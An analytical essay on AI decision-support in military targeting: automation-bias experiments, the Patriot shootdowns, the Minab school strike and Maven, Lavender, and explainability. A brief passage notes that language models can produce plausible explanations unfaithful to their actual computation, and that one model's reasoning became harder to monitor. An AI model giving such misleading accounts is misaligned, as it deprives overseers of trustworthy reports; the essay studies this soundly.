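In the West Point experiment, cadets received the advice in a message after they had answered. Software such as Maven puts its output on the image itself, where it can influence what an analyst sees from the start. The Australian study *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* (Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues) tested this arrangement with 81 trainee officers in August and September 2024. The team filmed actors in realistic scenes and asked each trainee to play a gunner using a remotely controlled weapon to cover colleagues from 500 metres away.

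Each clip lasted about 20 seconds and showed a stranger carrying a weapon or something harmless, such as a camera or phone. The trainee could shoot by moving a crosshair and clicking the mouse. The rules allowed shooting only after "positive identification for hostile intent". Some clips had labels like those of a vision system, some correct and some incorrect, and the rest had no labels.

Neither correct nor incorrect labels made a statistically significant difference to whether trainees decided correctly. What the stranger was carrying mattered a great deal. In one set of clips, the published coefficients imply that trainees were right more than nine times in ten when the stranger had a rifle, but only about three times in ten when it was a camera, which means they often shot someone who posed no threat. Correct labels seem to have done little here to prevent the kind of error that advocates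 of AI on the battlefield hope it will prevent.

Because the experiment used 81 people and several versions of the clips, its estimates are imprecise, and it could have missed a moderate effect of the labels. The researchers had also warned the trainees that labels might be wrong, which may have led some to ignore them. Another explanation, from Dobos and colleagues, is that people who can see a scene for themselves prefer their own eyes to a machine's description.

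If that is right, the result applies to vehicle detectors much more than to a system like Lavender, whose scores an officer can't check by looking at a picture. The Australian trainees could disregard the software because they had another source of information.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Soldiers who operate air defences usually can't see what they are shooting at. The Patriot is an American missile system whose radar tracks objects in the air and whose software classifies them, for example as aircraft or missiles. On 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery near the Kuwaiti border shot down a British Tornado jet returning from a mission over Iraq, killing both crew members. The software had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, so the soldiers believed it was heading for them.

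Britain's Ministry of Defence published its board of inquiry's findings in 2004. The soldiers had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The Tornado's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, did not respond to the battery's signal. The software's criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles were very broad, and the battery lacked communications equipment that would have given it a fuller picture of the air traffic. The army had trained the crew to react quickly and trust the system, but had given them little practice at spotting false alarms. The inquiry thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

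On 2 April another Patriot battery mistook a US Navy Hornet for a ballistic missile and shot it down, killing the pilot. A 2005 report by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that the Patriot operated largely automatically and that the army had trained operators to trust the software. This approach suited heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq there were few enemy missiles and about 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft. Under those conditions, even a system that very rarely misclassified objects was likely to mistake a friendly aircraft for a missile eventually. The board wanted operators to be more involved and have more control.

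These cases are the clearest evidence that soldiers in war act on a machine's mistakes, but they are weaker evidence of automation bias as a quirk of individual psychology. The crew that shot down the Tornado had a minute to decide, no view of the jet and instructions to trust the system. If the software had been right, holding fire could have killed them. Under the decision rule, their own survival adds to the value of a correct shot, which lowers the level of certainty at which firing seems worthwhile. Most careful people in that position might have fired. The mistakes an army could have prevented came earlier, in the classification criteria, the missing equipment and the training.

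Despite the Patriot case, soldiers under pressure don't always follow the machine's output. Kahn and colleagues point out that in 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting correct information from their own ship's combat system.

### What a survey can show about war

The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes, and cadets earned the same small course credit however many planes they got right. None of the experiments put anyone in danger. No participant had been awake all night or had several hundred targets to clear before morning. The ten-second limit in the aircraft task created some time pressure, but only for ten pictures. People who know researchers are studying their decisions may also take more care than they would on an ordinary shift.

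These omissions would matter less if they affected cadets and civilians, or humans and algorithms, in the same way, because a comparison between two groups can be sound even when the absolute rates are unrealistic. It would be reasonable to expect West Point cadets to resist bad advice better than untrained people of their age in some real settings too. But the 8.3 percent rate at which they followed bad advice is not a reasonable estimate for war, because it depends on the pictures, the time limit and how often the adviser was wrong.

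The last of these is especially unrealistic. People have no reason to stop checking an adviser that is wrong half the time. But a good targeting system might be wrong once in a hundred cases, and after weeks of correct boxes an analyst may look at the next one only briefly. A review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. If an army improves its software, its analysts may therefore catch a smaller share of the remaining errors. The total number of mistakes could still fall if the software improves faster than the checking deteriorates.

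The experiments also test only one of the two forms of automation bias. Kahn and colleagues could count how often people followed wrong advice, but not how often they missed something because the software had failed to point it out, since participants could change an answer only after receiving advice. Yet missed objects are a large part of the risk in a system like Maven. If civilians are sheltering in a barn and nothing on the screen marks it, the analyst has no recommendation to accept or reject.

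Participants in laboratory experiments also face no blame for their decisions. Dobos and colleagues describe a motive that some researchers call moral buffering, in which people follow a machine partly to feel less guilt if the result is terrible. An officer whose decision could kill thirty villagers has much more reason to follow the software for this purpose than a trainee who clicks on an actor in a film. But the prospect of an investigation might also make the officer check more thoroughly. Existing experiments can't determine which motive is stronger.

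These experiments also leave out the organisation around the soldier. Georgia Tech (2026) published an argument that the results of military decision support depend more on organisations than on technology, and that permissive rules of engagement probably did more than automation bias to cause excessive civilian deaths in Gaza. Kahn and colleagues similarly point out that if headquarters orders analysts to accept every target above a certain score, analysts who obey may approve bad targets without being biased. The Patriot crews' training somewhat resembled such an order. Kahn and colleagues suggest experiments on whole teams, and on sergeants and more senior officers, whose habits may differ from those of 22-year-old cadets.

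In experiments so far, most participants did not rubber-stamp a computer's recommendations when they had time to think and something to check the advice against. This is evidence against the claim that soldiers will inevitably do so. But an army can take away the time by setting a pace that leaves seconds for each target, and the means of checking by supplying scores without the evidence behind them.

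## Do people still check targets when software speeds up targeting?

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, a US missile strike destroyed the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. More than 150 people died, most of them children. Software had helped prepare the target list, and people had reviewed the target at several stages before launch.

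Bloomberg gives the fullest account of those reviews, published in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Bloomberg spoke to officials directly involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation, but it names none of them, and the Pentagon has not published its findings. Outsiders can use satellite images to check what the site looked like, but they can't yet check who knew what inside US Central Command (Centcom), which carried out the attack.

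### How a school stayed on a target list

The school stood beside an Iranian Revolutionary Guard naval base and had once been part of it. Livingstone (2026) reports in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* that Amnesty International used satellite images to date the wall separating them to between 2013 and 2016. The school seems to have had its own walls and entrances by 2017. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. These are the best-supported facts in the case because they rest on images that anyone can buy.

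The US military's main record still described the site as a Guard facility. Bloomberg's sources say one analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but logged them in a system not connected to the database that targeting staff use. A US official gave a similar account in the Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, and said the people who developed targets did not know the building was a school. The two reports support each other, though both may rely on the same officials. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) runs the old database and its replacement, and the switch between them is late. The agency did not directly address the flaws when Bloomberg asked about them, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

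In late February the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming opening attack. The New Indian Express, summarising Bloomberg's report, writes that diplomatic talks had collapsed shortly before, leaving staff only days to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets. US forces hit more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours. The Minab site went into Maven with its old label and came out among the targets recommended for the first day. People involved in the review said Maven cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to several minutes.

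Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders then reviewed the proposed target and reportedly stayed highly confident in its military label. But someone familiar with the strike told The Washington Post (2026) that there was at first "some confusion on why it was on the target list".

Centcom's civilian-harm team did not review the site. Defense Secretary Hegseth's cuts had reduced the team from ten people to one, and officials say commanders had also chosen not to involve it in planning. The team's review was not mandatory but had become routine in recent years. The officials don't know whether a review would have saved the school. The team's job included mapping the civilian surroundings of a target, and a playground had been visible from space for eight years, but the imagery specialists could also have seen it.

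The cuts may have removed another safeguard. Wes Bryant, a former branch chief at the Pentagon's civilian-protection office, told the Associated Press that the cuts stopped the office's work on updating no-strike lists of schools, hospitals and other protected sites. He said staff already knew the lists were out of date. Bryant speaks under his own name, which is unusual in this case, but he has not shown that an updated list would have included this school.

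### How many people died

The most detailed count comes from Airwars, a London group that tracks conflicts. It identified 157 of the dead by name from open sources, according to the Associated Press. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) gives the Minab prosecutor's figures, which include the unborn child of a pregnant teacher. *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the UN mission's count.

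| Who counted | Dead | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecutor in Minab, April | 156 | 120 pupils |
| Airwars | 157 named, possibly up to 168 | 123 named |
| UN fact-finding mission | 157 | 123 |
| Iranian state media, according to the Associated Press | 168 | no separate figure |
| Iranian state media, according to CNN | 168 children and 14 adults | 168 |

The two versions of the state media figure can't both be right, and someone may have mistaken a total of 168 for the number of children. Some earlier reports gave higher totals, such as Klare's figure of over 170. The number of missiles is also uncertain. Bloomberg and the UN mission say two hit the school, but the Associated Press could not verify the number.

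### An inquiry that nobody outside can read

The evidence that the United States carried out the strike is strong. ProPublica reports that the research group Bellingcat authenticated a video of a Tomahawk, a US cruise missile, striking next to the school. Within a week, the military's own first assessments also indicated that the United States was responsible, according to CNN's Cohen in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. President Trump has said he doesn't think the United States did it, and the government has not publicly accepted responsibility.

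The Pentagon began its full investigation in March, and the general in charge, who came from outside Centcom, submitted a first version of the report in April. Cohen's sources say that by early July the military had still not ordered a standard third stage of damage assessment, in which analysts, usually from the DIA, review all the relevant imagery and intelligence. A US official replied that the investigation was meant to replace this stage, and that the report needed further work because the failures went back years and involved several layers of the military.

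In October, Bloomberg reported that senior officials intended to withhold the report on the Iran school strike until after the midterm elections on 3 November. Bloomberg's article, which appears in The Straits Times as *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, said investigators had found that flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and over-reliance on AI contributed to the attack. The Pentagon says the investigation is continuing, and it had not announced a release date by 23 October. UN investigators reported in September that there were reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, but they could not question Centcom's staff about how the staff had used Maven.

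### The warnings that commanders reportedly bypassed

In July, CNN published the most serious allegation, citing three sources who said senior commanders had bypassed warnings in critical databases that intelligence on potential Iranian targets was severely out of date. Two of the sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds, from the same CNN report, that the alerts were part of the Pentagon's target-development platform. Common Dreams, also relying on CNN, says senior officials received messages about the problem.

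If this is right, the commanders knew their records were unreliable, so the approval of the school was more than an honest mistake about an old record. The allegation fits what Bloomberg's sources say about the hurry and the old data. But all three articles depend on one outlet and the same few unnamed people, and at least one of CNN's sources resents the secrecy at Centcom. Nobody has published the warnings themselves.

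It isn't clear how specific the warnings were. A message that the record for this building was ten years old and needed checking would have given a commander a strong reason to take the building off the target list. A general notice that much of the Iran database was old would have made the choice harder, because it might have applied to hundreds of targets. Even then, the commander could have postponed the doubtful ones or ordered checks first on those closest to homes and shops. Trump's wish for a big opening attack doesn't explain why this building had to be hit on the first day.

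Officials cited by Bloomberg say that some Centcom staff expected Maven to flag stale information or inconsistencies, and that it is unclear why. This is hard to reconcile with CNN's report that some software did flag stale information. If CNN is right, the alerts may have come from a different program, or have reached senior commanders but not the staff who worked on individual targets. Adding more alerts will do little good if the people who receive them have no time to act on them or can dismiss them without giving a reason.

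### Was the software at fault?

A Palantir spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company isn't responsible for the quality of the data or for detecting flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing shows its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government has primary responsibility for the data. They added that people who use such tools often come to expect things the contract doesn't promise.

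Others also blame people and records. People briefed on the investigation told The New York Times (2026) in March that it was still unclear who had failed to verify the data, and the error did not surprise current and former officials. An article in Lawfare, written amid speculation that Anthropic's Claude had contributed to the strike, argues that the problem is the Defense Department's conduct, not the presence of AI. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Centcom, believes that a person made the final decision.

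The military has made this kind of mistake without AI. In 1999 US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. George Tenet, then CIA director, told Congress that none of the databases used to verify the target had the embassy's correct location, and that no stage of the review had caught the error.

This is consistent with the reported finding of over-reliance on AI, because people can rely too much on software that works as designed. In Lee and See's terms, the staff who expected Maven to catch old records were wrong about its purpose. A better vision model might not have helped, since the error was in a record that somebody had written years earlier. The software most likely contributed by making it possible to produce a list of more than 1,000 targets so quickly. Planners working by hand might have had the same wrong record but not reached it on the first day.

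After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that rechecks the underlying intelligence and looks for reasons to disqualify a target. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it has already caught some anomalies. That is encouraging, but without knowing how many it missed, a commander can't tell whether to trust it as much as some of Centcom's staff had already trusted Maven.

### Twenty seconds for a name

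The best-known claim about hurried approvals concerns Lavender, the Israeli system that scores people in Gaza as possible fighters. In April 2024, +972 and Local Call published accounts from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, who said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving it and did dozens a day. The main check was reportedly whether the target was a man, because the armed groups have no women fighters, so a woman on the list was a mistake.

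According to the same officers, the army checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found that Lavender was right about 90 percent of the time. It then let officers adopt the lists without examining the data behind them. If the 90 percent rate held for all 37,000 names, about 3,700 were wrong. Checking for women would not protect a man whom the software had confused with a fighter because they shared a name or because he had been given the fighter's old phone. At 20 seconds per name, one officer could check the whole list in about 26 eight-hour shifts.

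The Israeli military disputes this account, saying that it does not use AI to identify terrorists or predict who is one, and that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. But the directives do not show whether officers followed them, and the six officers were describing what they and their colleagues did. The 20 seconds in their account may have covered only one step, though. Other staff may have spent much longer on the same person before or after it, for instance when they located him or chose a weapon. Without the military's records, outsiders cannot tell how many targets got only the short check.

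Even if the 20-second figure is accurate, it doesn't prove automation bias, because the officers may have been following policy. The experiments in which soldiers deferred to software less than critics expected don't refute the officers' account, because the soldiers had no such policy to follow.

### How many minutes does each target get?

The time available for checking each target is

minutes per target = reviewers × hours worked × 60 / targets

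Suppose an army has to clear 1,000 targets in three days and has ten analysts, each working 12 hours a day. The number of targets is similar to the one in Iran, but the other figures are invented. Together the analysts have 360 hours, or about 22 minutes per target. If two analysts have to examine each target separately, each has about 11 minutes. A single lawyer who has to review all 1,000 targets while working the same hours has just over two minutes for each.

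Now suppose that re-verifying an old record takes an hour, because someone has to find a recent image, compare it with the file and search other agencies' systems for notes like the one from 2019. The ten analysts can do this for 360 targets, and the other 640 go forward based on the existing record alone. To re-verify all 1,000, the army needs either 28 analysts or a little over eight days with the original ten.

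Software that prepares the list in minutes doesn't change these figures, because it speeds up proposing targets, not checking them. It could still lead to more scrutiny of each target if the army moved the staff who used to prepare lists to checking them. By Bloomberg's account, the time saved before the Iran campaign went into meeting a shorter deadline. Commanders chose to use the time that way, an option they had only because of the software.

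An army that can re-verify only 360 targets should prioritize those with old records and those in populated areas. The Minab site was in a town and its label was about a decade old, so it would have been near the top of the list. Some reformers would also set a minimum time for each decision, but this helps only if it is long enough for someone to look at new evidence, since an officer who spent ten minutes rereading the old record would still see the site listed as a Guard base.

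### Why five signatures may not be five checks

Extra reviewers, like a second source of data, help most when their errors are independent. Suppose five people review a target, and each has a 50 percent chance of noticing that it is a school. If they use separate evidence, the chance that all five miss it is 0.5^5, or about 3 percent. If they all read the same database entry, whatever misleads the first is likely to mislead the rest, and the chance can be close to 50 percent. The reports on Minab describe something like this shared error, with specialists at each stage confident in the same wrong label.

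Reviewers may also try less hard when they know that others are checking. An imagery specialist with 11 minutes might reasonably assume that the intelligence staff have confirmed what the building is, while the intelligence staff assume that the specialist would notice a playground. If this reduces each person's chance of catching an error from 50 to 20 percent, the error gets past all five about 33 percent of the time, even if they each use separate evidence. A single reviewer who caught 70 percent of errors because they knew nobody else would look would miss 30 percent, slightly fewer than the five together.

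People can assume that software has checked a target, just as they might assume a colleague has. Some of Centcom's staff reportedly thought Maven would flag bad records, while its manufacturer says it was never responsible for the quality of the records. A lawyer or commander at the end of the process might then see a target that had apparently passed checks by several people and a computer, although nobody had compared the label with a recent picture. Objecting also takes more effort than agreeing, because an officer who holds up a target an hour before the attack has to explain why, and he may have no evidence except a feeling that the file is old.

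Giving at least one reviewer different evidence and a different task would help. Most people in the chain ask whether the file supports an attack, while a civilian-harm team asks who lives, works or studies at the site and can find the answer in sources outside the file. This suggests that excluding Centcom's team did more damage than removing another reader of the same file would have.

### More strikes, all of them lawful

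Shereshevsky and Yuval Shany of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem argue that fast targeting would be dangerous even if all these problems were solved and every target were lawful, because it erodes what they call the principle of restraint in the law of war. The law never obliges an army to carry out every attack it permits. Armies have often held back for moral or practical reasons, or because they couldn't find enough targets. Software weakens the last of these limits. In Shereshevsky's illustration, a human-led process finds 100 legitimate targets in a year, while an AI system generates 50 a day.

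At that rate the system would produce 18,250 targets a year. If each strike were expected to kill two civilians and each were proportionate, the army could expect to kill 200 civilians a year with the first process and 36,500 with the second. Proportionality applies to each attack separately and does not limit the yearly total.

The comparison probably overstates the danger in one respect. An army working down a longer list reaches less valuable targets, and a smaller military advantage justifies less civilian harm, so proportionality should forbid more of the later strikes. In practice, as Shereshevsky points out, the rule leaves commanders broad discretion, so a commander who wants to keep attacking may easily judge the advantage to be large enough. A long list could also save lives if the army has few bombs and uses the extra choice to pick targets far from civilians. Shereshevsky is most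 worried about wars in which deep hostility makes each side want to hit as much as it can.

He and Shany suggest stricter proportionality rules for strikes aided by decision-support systems. The law could presume such a strike illegal if the expected civilian harm exceeds a fixed threshold, or could allow civilian harm only in strikes on high-value targets. States would have to agree on what counts as high value, and Shereshevsky acknowledges that a defender might respond by placing more of its forces among civilians. A fixed threshold might also tempt an attacker to deny that software played any part in a strike, and the denial would be hard to disprove once most targets pass through a system like Maven.

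Shereshevsky says that his argument is theoretical and that he has no data showing the effect. He leaves open whether armies in bitter urban wars would destroy much less without the software or would attack as many targets as their staff could find. The Iran campaign can't settle this, since nobody knows how many targets Centcom would have struck without Maven. But the harm he describes would remain even if the software made no errors, and a commander who judged the software only by whether its targets were genuine could easily overlook it.

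## Does a commander need to understand how the algorithm decides?

The staff who reviewed the school in Minab could have known exactly how Maven's vision models work and still have approved the strike, because the reported error was in an old database record. Knowing the record's age would have helped them far more. Both kinds of knowledge count as understanding the system. People who argue about whether commanders need to understand the system often don't specify which kind they mean.

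Suppose Maven has drawn a box around a vehicle under some trees and labelled it a rocket launcher with a score of 0.9. A commander might want to know four things about that box.

An engineer could explain that the software turns the picture into numbers, multiplies them by millions of weights learned in training, and repeats this through many layers until it produces a score. These steps are the same whether the picture shows a military vehicle or a milk tanker, so describing them doesn't explain why a particular vehicle got its score.

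The drivers of the output are the parts of the picture that raised the score, such as a rack of tubes on the vehicle's back or the tracks behind it.

The evidence is anything that helps show whether the vehicle is a launcher. It might include a closer picture from a second drone and a radar record of a rocket fired from the same field an hour earlier, each with its date and source.

The failure conditions are the circumstances in which the detector tends to be wrong. Tests might show that it finds nine in ten launchers on open ground but only half of those under trees, and that it often mistakes timber lorries for launchers.

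Understanding how the software works and what drives its scores is different from having evidence about the vehicle, and a commander can have a great deal of one and almost none of the other. The software's failure conditions connect the two, because they determine how much a commander can infer about the vehicle from a score this software produces in this place.

### Heat maps, small changes and look-alikes

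Most software for explaining AI tries to show which parts of the input drove the output. Feature attribution estimates how much each part contributed, often displaying the result as a heat map over the picture. Newen, Bodemer and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI*, distinguish local explanations, which cover a single output, from global ones, which describe a model's behavior across a whole dataset. LIME, a popular local method, hides different patches of the picture, records how the model's score changes and fits a simple formula to the results.

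Shapley values, which come from game theory, credit each feature with the average of what it adds to every combination of the other features. Suppose the detector uses only two features, the tubes and the tracks.

| What the detector can see | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1 |
| Tubes only | 0.3 |
| Tracks only | 0.5 |
| Both | 0.9 |

Revealing the tubes adds 0.2 to the score if the tracks are hidden and 0.4 if they are visible, so the tubes get the average, 0.3, as their credit. Revealing the tracks adds 0.4 if the tubes are hidden and 0.6 if they are visible, so the tracks get 0.5. The two credits add up to 0.8, the full rise in the score from 0.1 to 0.9. An analyst would learn that the detector relies more on the tracks, which any heavy lorry leaves, than on the tubes. With 20 features there are over a million combinations, so programs usually try only a sample of them. Newen and colleagues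 note that people outside the field often can't interpret the results.

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have changed the output. For example, without the tracks, this vehicle would have scored 0.3, perhaps too low for a box. For a man scored as a probable fighter, the explanation might be that he would have fallen below the cut-off if he had not changed his phone twice. An analyst could then check whether he lost his phone when he fled his home. But many changes can alter the same output, and a program that reports one may leave out another that would worry the analyst more.

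Example-based explanations show the training pictures that the model treats as most similar to the new one. If the five most similar pictures all show launchers in bare desert, the analyst has a hint that the model was trained on few pictures of woodland. Few other kinds of explanation give any indication of the conditions in which a model may fail.

### Explanations that are plausible but wrong

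An explanation is faithful if it describes what produced the output. Many explanations are plausible without being faithful, and a busy officer has no easy way to tell the difference.

Attribution can go wrong because of how it is measured. To measure what the tubes contribute, a program has to hide them, and the result depends on what it puts in their place. A grey patch, a blur and invented foliage may each produce a different score. The detector may also never have been trained on images with grey patches, in which case part of the effect attributed to the tubes comes from the patch itself.

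Even an accurate heat map can mislead. Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, describes an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin in which a model identified a picture of a dog. One heat map marked the evidence for a Siberian husky and another marked the evidence for a transverse flute, yet the two looked very similar. Someone who saw only the husky map might have thought the model had good reasons for its answer, but the map showed only which parts of the picture the model had used, not what it had recognised there. Similarly, a bright patch over the back of a vehicle is equally consistent with a launcher and a load of timber.

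Language models can explain their answers in ordinary English, which makes these explanations the easiest to read and perhaps to trust wrongly. A model generates an explanation the same way it generates any other text, and nothing guarantees that it matches the computation behind the answer. Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and engineers can monitor that text for signs of trouble. In September 2026, however, OpenAI reported that its newest model's written reasoning had become harder to monitor. An analyst who asks such a model why a building is on a target list may get a fluent explanation that has little to do with how the building was selected.

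### How much should an explanation change a commander's mind?

An explanation gives a commander a reason for more confidence only if it would probably have looked different had the software been wrong. Bayes' rule states this exactly:

odds after = odds before × (chance of this explanation if the flag is right / chance of it if the flag is wrong)

Suppose 18 of 67 flagged vehicles are real launchers, the same proportion as among the flagged people in the earlier example, where one person in fifty was a target. The odds that a flagged vehicle is a launcher are 18 to 49, a probability of 27 percent. Now suppose a heat map highlights the back of the vehicle for 90 percent of the real launchers and 80 percent of the false alarms, because logs look like tubes. That highlight multiplies the odds by only 1.125, which raises the probability to 29 percent. If it makes an analyst feel 80 percent sure,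 the analyst's trust is less well calibrated than it was without the map.

A recent close-up that appears to show tubes is much stronger evidence if such images appear to show them on 90 percent of real launchers and only 5 percent of other vehicles. That result is 18 times as likely for a launcher as for another vehicle, and it raises the probability that the vehicle is a launcher to 87 percent.

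An analyst learns more from a heat map by checking it for signs of error than by treating it as confirmation. On the same figures, the map highlights something other than the vehicle's back for 10 percent of real launchers and 20 percent of false alarms. Seeing this should lower the probability that the vehicle is a launcher from 27 to about 16 percent.

### Do explanations improve decisions or only increase acceptance?

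Few developers test how their explanations affect people. According to Newen and colleagues, computer scientists often claim that people can interpret a new method without testing it, or test it on very few subjects. Existing experiments have mixed results, and most took place outside combat settings.

Hood (2023), in a monograph from the US National Intelligence University, found that experienced professionals were more accurate at cognitive tasks when an AI agent's recommendations were relatively explainable, but that self-assessed experts still engaged only grudgingly with the more sophisticated algorithms. People who called themselves non-experts were significantly more likely to accept recommendations that the agent presented differently each time, even though varying the presentation doesn't improve the advice.

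In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), Gor, Sung and colleagues studied 23 experienced trivia players who competed in teams with 16 AI agents. On some questions, the players first agreed on their own answer. They then saw two agents' suggestions, each with a confidence score and a written explanation, and gave a final answer. The researchers could therefore measure how the advice changed the players' minds across 1,440 decisions.

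Explanations that cited specific clues from the question helped players abandon wrong answers 12 percent more often, so they improved decisions and not just acceptance. But the features that made players trust an explanation, such as quotations and surface similarity, differed from those that predicted a correct answer, such as coherent reasoning. In one round, the question was which element lies midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. One agent reasoned correctly but got the arithmetic wrong and answered carbon with 93 percent confidence. Another clearly explained the correct answer, nitrogen, with 87 percent confidence. In general, when players and agents disagreed, the agents' confidence scores were hardly better than chance at showing who was right.

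The teams missed 3.9 percent of their chances to benefit from correct advice, and bad advice misled them 1.7 percent of the time. They missed 64.5 percent of those chances when one of the agents agreed with their own wrong answer, and strong teams were especially prone to this. A targeting officer who already believes a building is a base, and has one source that agrees, may be just as hard to persuade with a good explanation from another. The agents ran on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now old, so their error rates are a poor guide to those of current software. The players' habits in judging an explanation are less likely to be out of date.

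Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, studied what people should learn before they use explanations. In October 2025, 418 people from a representative British sample each assessed software that looked for skin cancer in 15 photographs. They saw a score for the likelihood of melanoma, a heat map, and a reliability score for how closely the photo resembled the software's training data. In one example, the melanoma score was 98 out of 100 and the heat map overlapped 90 percent with an outline drawn by experts, but the reliability score was 11. Someone who looked only at the heat map would not have known that the photo bore little resemblance to the training data.

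The researchers gave five groups different introductions to the software. Some saw examples of confident predictions, some saw unconfident ones, and one group was also shown the software's limitations, including that rotating, blurring or brightening a photo could greatly change the prediction for the same mole. Disclosing limitations was the only part of the introductions that reliably affected how closely people's trust in individual predictions matched the software's performance. The particular cases people saw explained much more of the variation than the introductions did, and participants didn't become steadily better calibrated as they worked through the 15 cases.

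Every group saw the same panel, so this experiment can't show what the heat map added. It does suggest that what people know about failure conditions affects their trust, even when they already have an explanation of each output. The participants were members of the public whose only stake was a small bonus, and a trained imagery analyst might have learned more from experience.

### The added information in *Black Box Warfare*

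The second experiment in *Black Box Warfare* comes closest to the commander's situation. In the replica targeting system, Israeli soldiers had preferred intelligence from human analysts to that from software. Shereshevsky says this preference disappeared when the researchers added information. The abstract makes the slightly more cautious claim that "explainable AI" features reduced the aversion to algorithms and promoted more thoughtful evaluations.

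In the "explainable AI" experiment, the soldiers may have seen the source data behind the recommendation rather than how the model worked. A reader who summarised the paper under Schneier's post describes strike scenarios with three points of source data, and Shereshevsky writes only of "more detailed information". If the reader's summary is right, the experiment supports showing people the evidence more than it supports showing them heat maps or weights. An intercepted phone call can be both an input to the model and evidence about the target, but a list of three inputs doesn't show how much weight the model gave to each or what else it used.

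The published summaries describe soldiers' willingness to approve strikes but do not report that decisions became more accurate. A rise in approvals could reflect better or worse judgment. Suppose, hypothetically, that software proposes 100 targets, 80 of them lawful, and that soldiers approve 70 of the 100 without added information and 80 with it. The ten additional approvals could be for lawful or unlawful targets.

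| | Lawful targets approved | Unlawful targets approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without added information | 64 | 6 | 70 |
| With it, if soldiers judge better | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| With it, if they only accept more | 68 | 12 | 80 |

If soldiers also approve 80 of every 100 targets from human analysts, the approval gap between human and machine closes in both cases, but wrongful approvals fall by a third in one and double in the other. The gap could also close because soldiers became less willing to approve the human analysts' targets. "More thoughtful" soldiers probably do make fewer mistakes, but an army that wanted to adopt these features would need to test them on targets whose true status it knew.

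### The case for requiring explainability

The International Committee of the Red Cross has proposed a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. Wood notes that both the Red Cross and the US Defense Department treat explainability as a factor in the responsible development and use of military AI. Supporters of requiring explainability want it mainly for verifying targets, contesting errors and investigating strikes.

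The duty to take precautions requires verification, and an officer who gets only a label and a score can't check the label. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* argues that analysts would need to understand how such tools work even if, as the Israeli military maintains, the tools only find correlations in data. Senior commanders may have even less information, and a general who doesn't know that software produced a claim has no reason to ask about its error rate. According to the NZ Herald, reports to Israel's senior leaders did not indicate how the intelligence in them was derived, and several officers in the intelligence division had long worried that the technology's speed concealed its flaws.

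Explanations also let people contest an error before it kills someone. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) reports that Human Rights Watch examined Israeli military publications in 2024 and found descriptions of methods that could mark someone as a suspected fighter because of who they knew, which chat groups they had joined or how often they changed their phone or address. In Gaza, where people have fled repeatedly and borrow each other's phones, frequent changes of phone or address may be signs of displacement. An officer who sees only a man's score can't tell that these changes raised it, and so can't discount them. Human Rights Watch cautioned that Lavender's exact inputs were not fully accessible, and the Israeli military says that being in the database does not by itself make someone a lawful target.

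After a wrongful strike, investigators need to know whether the fault lay in a sensor, the model, a record or the person who read the screen. If they can't find out, the same fault may cause another wrongful strike the next day. A faithful account of what drove the model's output can be very valuable to them, and they have more time to study it than an operator does before a strike.

### Wood's case against a strict requirement

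Wood accepts that explanations help engineers design systems and find out why they failed, but argues that explanations are much less helpful to the soldiers who use those systems.

Many autonomous weapons contain no AI. An anti-radiation missile homes in on radar signals, and a ship's close-in gun classifies incoming objects mainly by speed and heading. A sailor needs to be able to predict what the gun will do, but not repair it. Some AI that is hard to understand also poses fairly little risk to civilians. Programs that beat human pilots in simulated dogfights are one example, because an opponent in a dogfight is unlikely to be a civilian.

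If a weapon operates without supervision, nobody is there to read its explanations during the attack. Wood argues that reading them beforehand doesn't work either, because nobody knows in advance which angles, temperatures and lighting the weapon will encounter. A list of every factor that might affect its decisions would be too long to use, and a short list would leave out something important.

When a person does supervise the system, the explanation has to be short enough to read in combat, so it omits subtle factors that may matter. A full explanation could require soldiers to become computer scientists. Wood also fears that armies would be tempted to cut training, on the theory that anyone who can read the explanation can run the system. They would then treat explainability as a "check box" for using a weapon that nobody really knows.

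Wood's alternative is a handler who knows a system's behaviour from long experience, as a soldier knows a combat dog. Wood claims to recognise six kinds of sniffing in a pet dog, Buddy, including a faster, more frantic kind that means food is near. A stranger who learned this rule would still not know how fast Buddy normally sniffs. On this view, a handler familiar with a system can predict its behaviour better than an outsider who has been given an explanation.

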